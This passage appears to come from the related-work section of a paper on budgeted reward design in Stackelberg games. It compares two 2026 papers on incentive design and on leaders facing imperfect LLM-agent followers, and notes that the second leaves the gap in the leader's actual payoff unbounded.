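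As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an algorithm for reward design with a budget that guarantees both a near-optimal payoff and protection against the worst near-optimal follower. Recent work addresses parts of the problem. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers a leader that makes side payments to several followers, each with its own MDP. The followers act independently, but the leader's payoff depends on what they do together. The paper analyses whether a method for the resulting two-level problem converges.

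*A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) allows the follower to learn an imperfect response and measures how far it is from the follower's best response. However, it evaluates the leader's strategy as if the follower responded perfectly and broke ties in the leader's favour. The leader's actual payoff can differ from this value, and the paper does not bound the difference. For reward design, the inequality for proportional top-ups provides such a bound.
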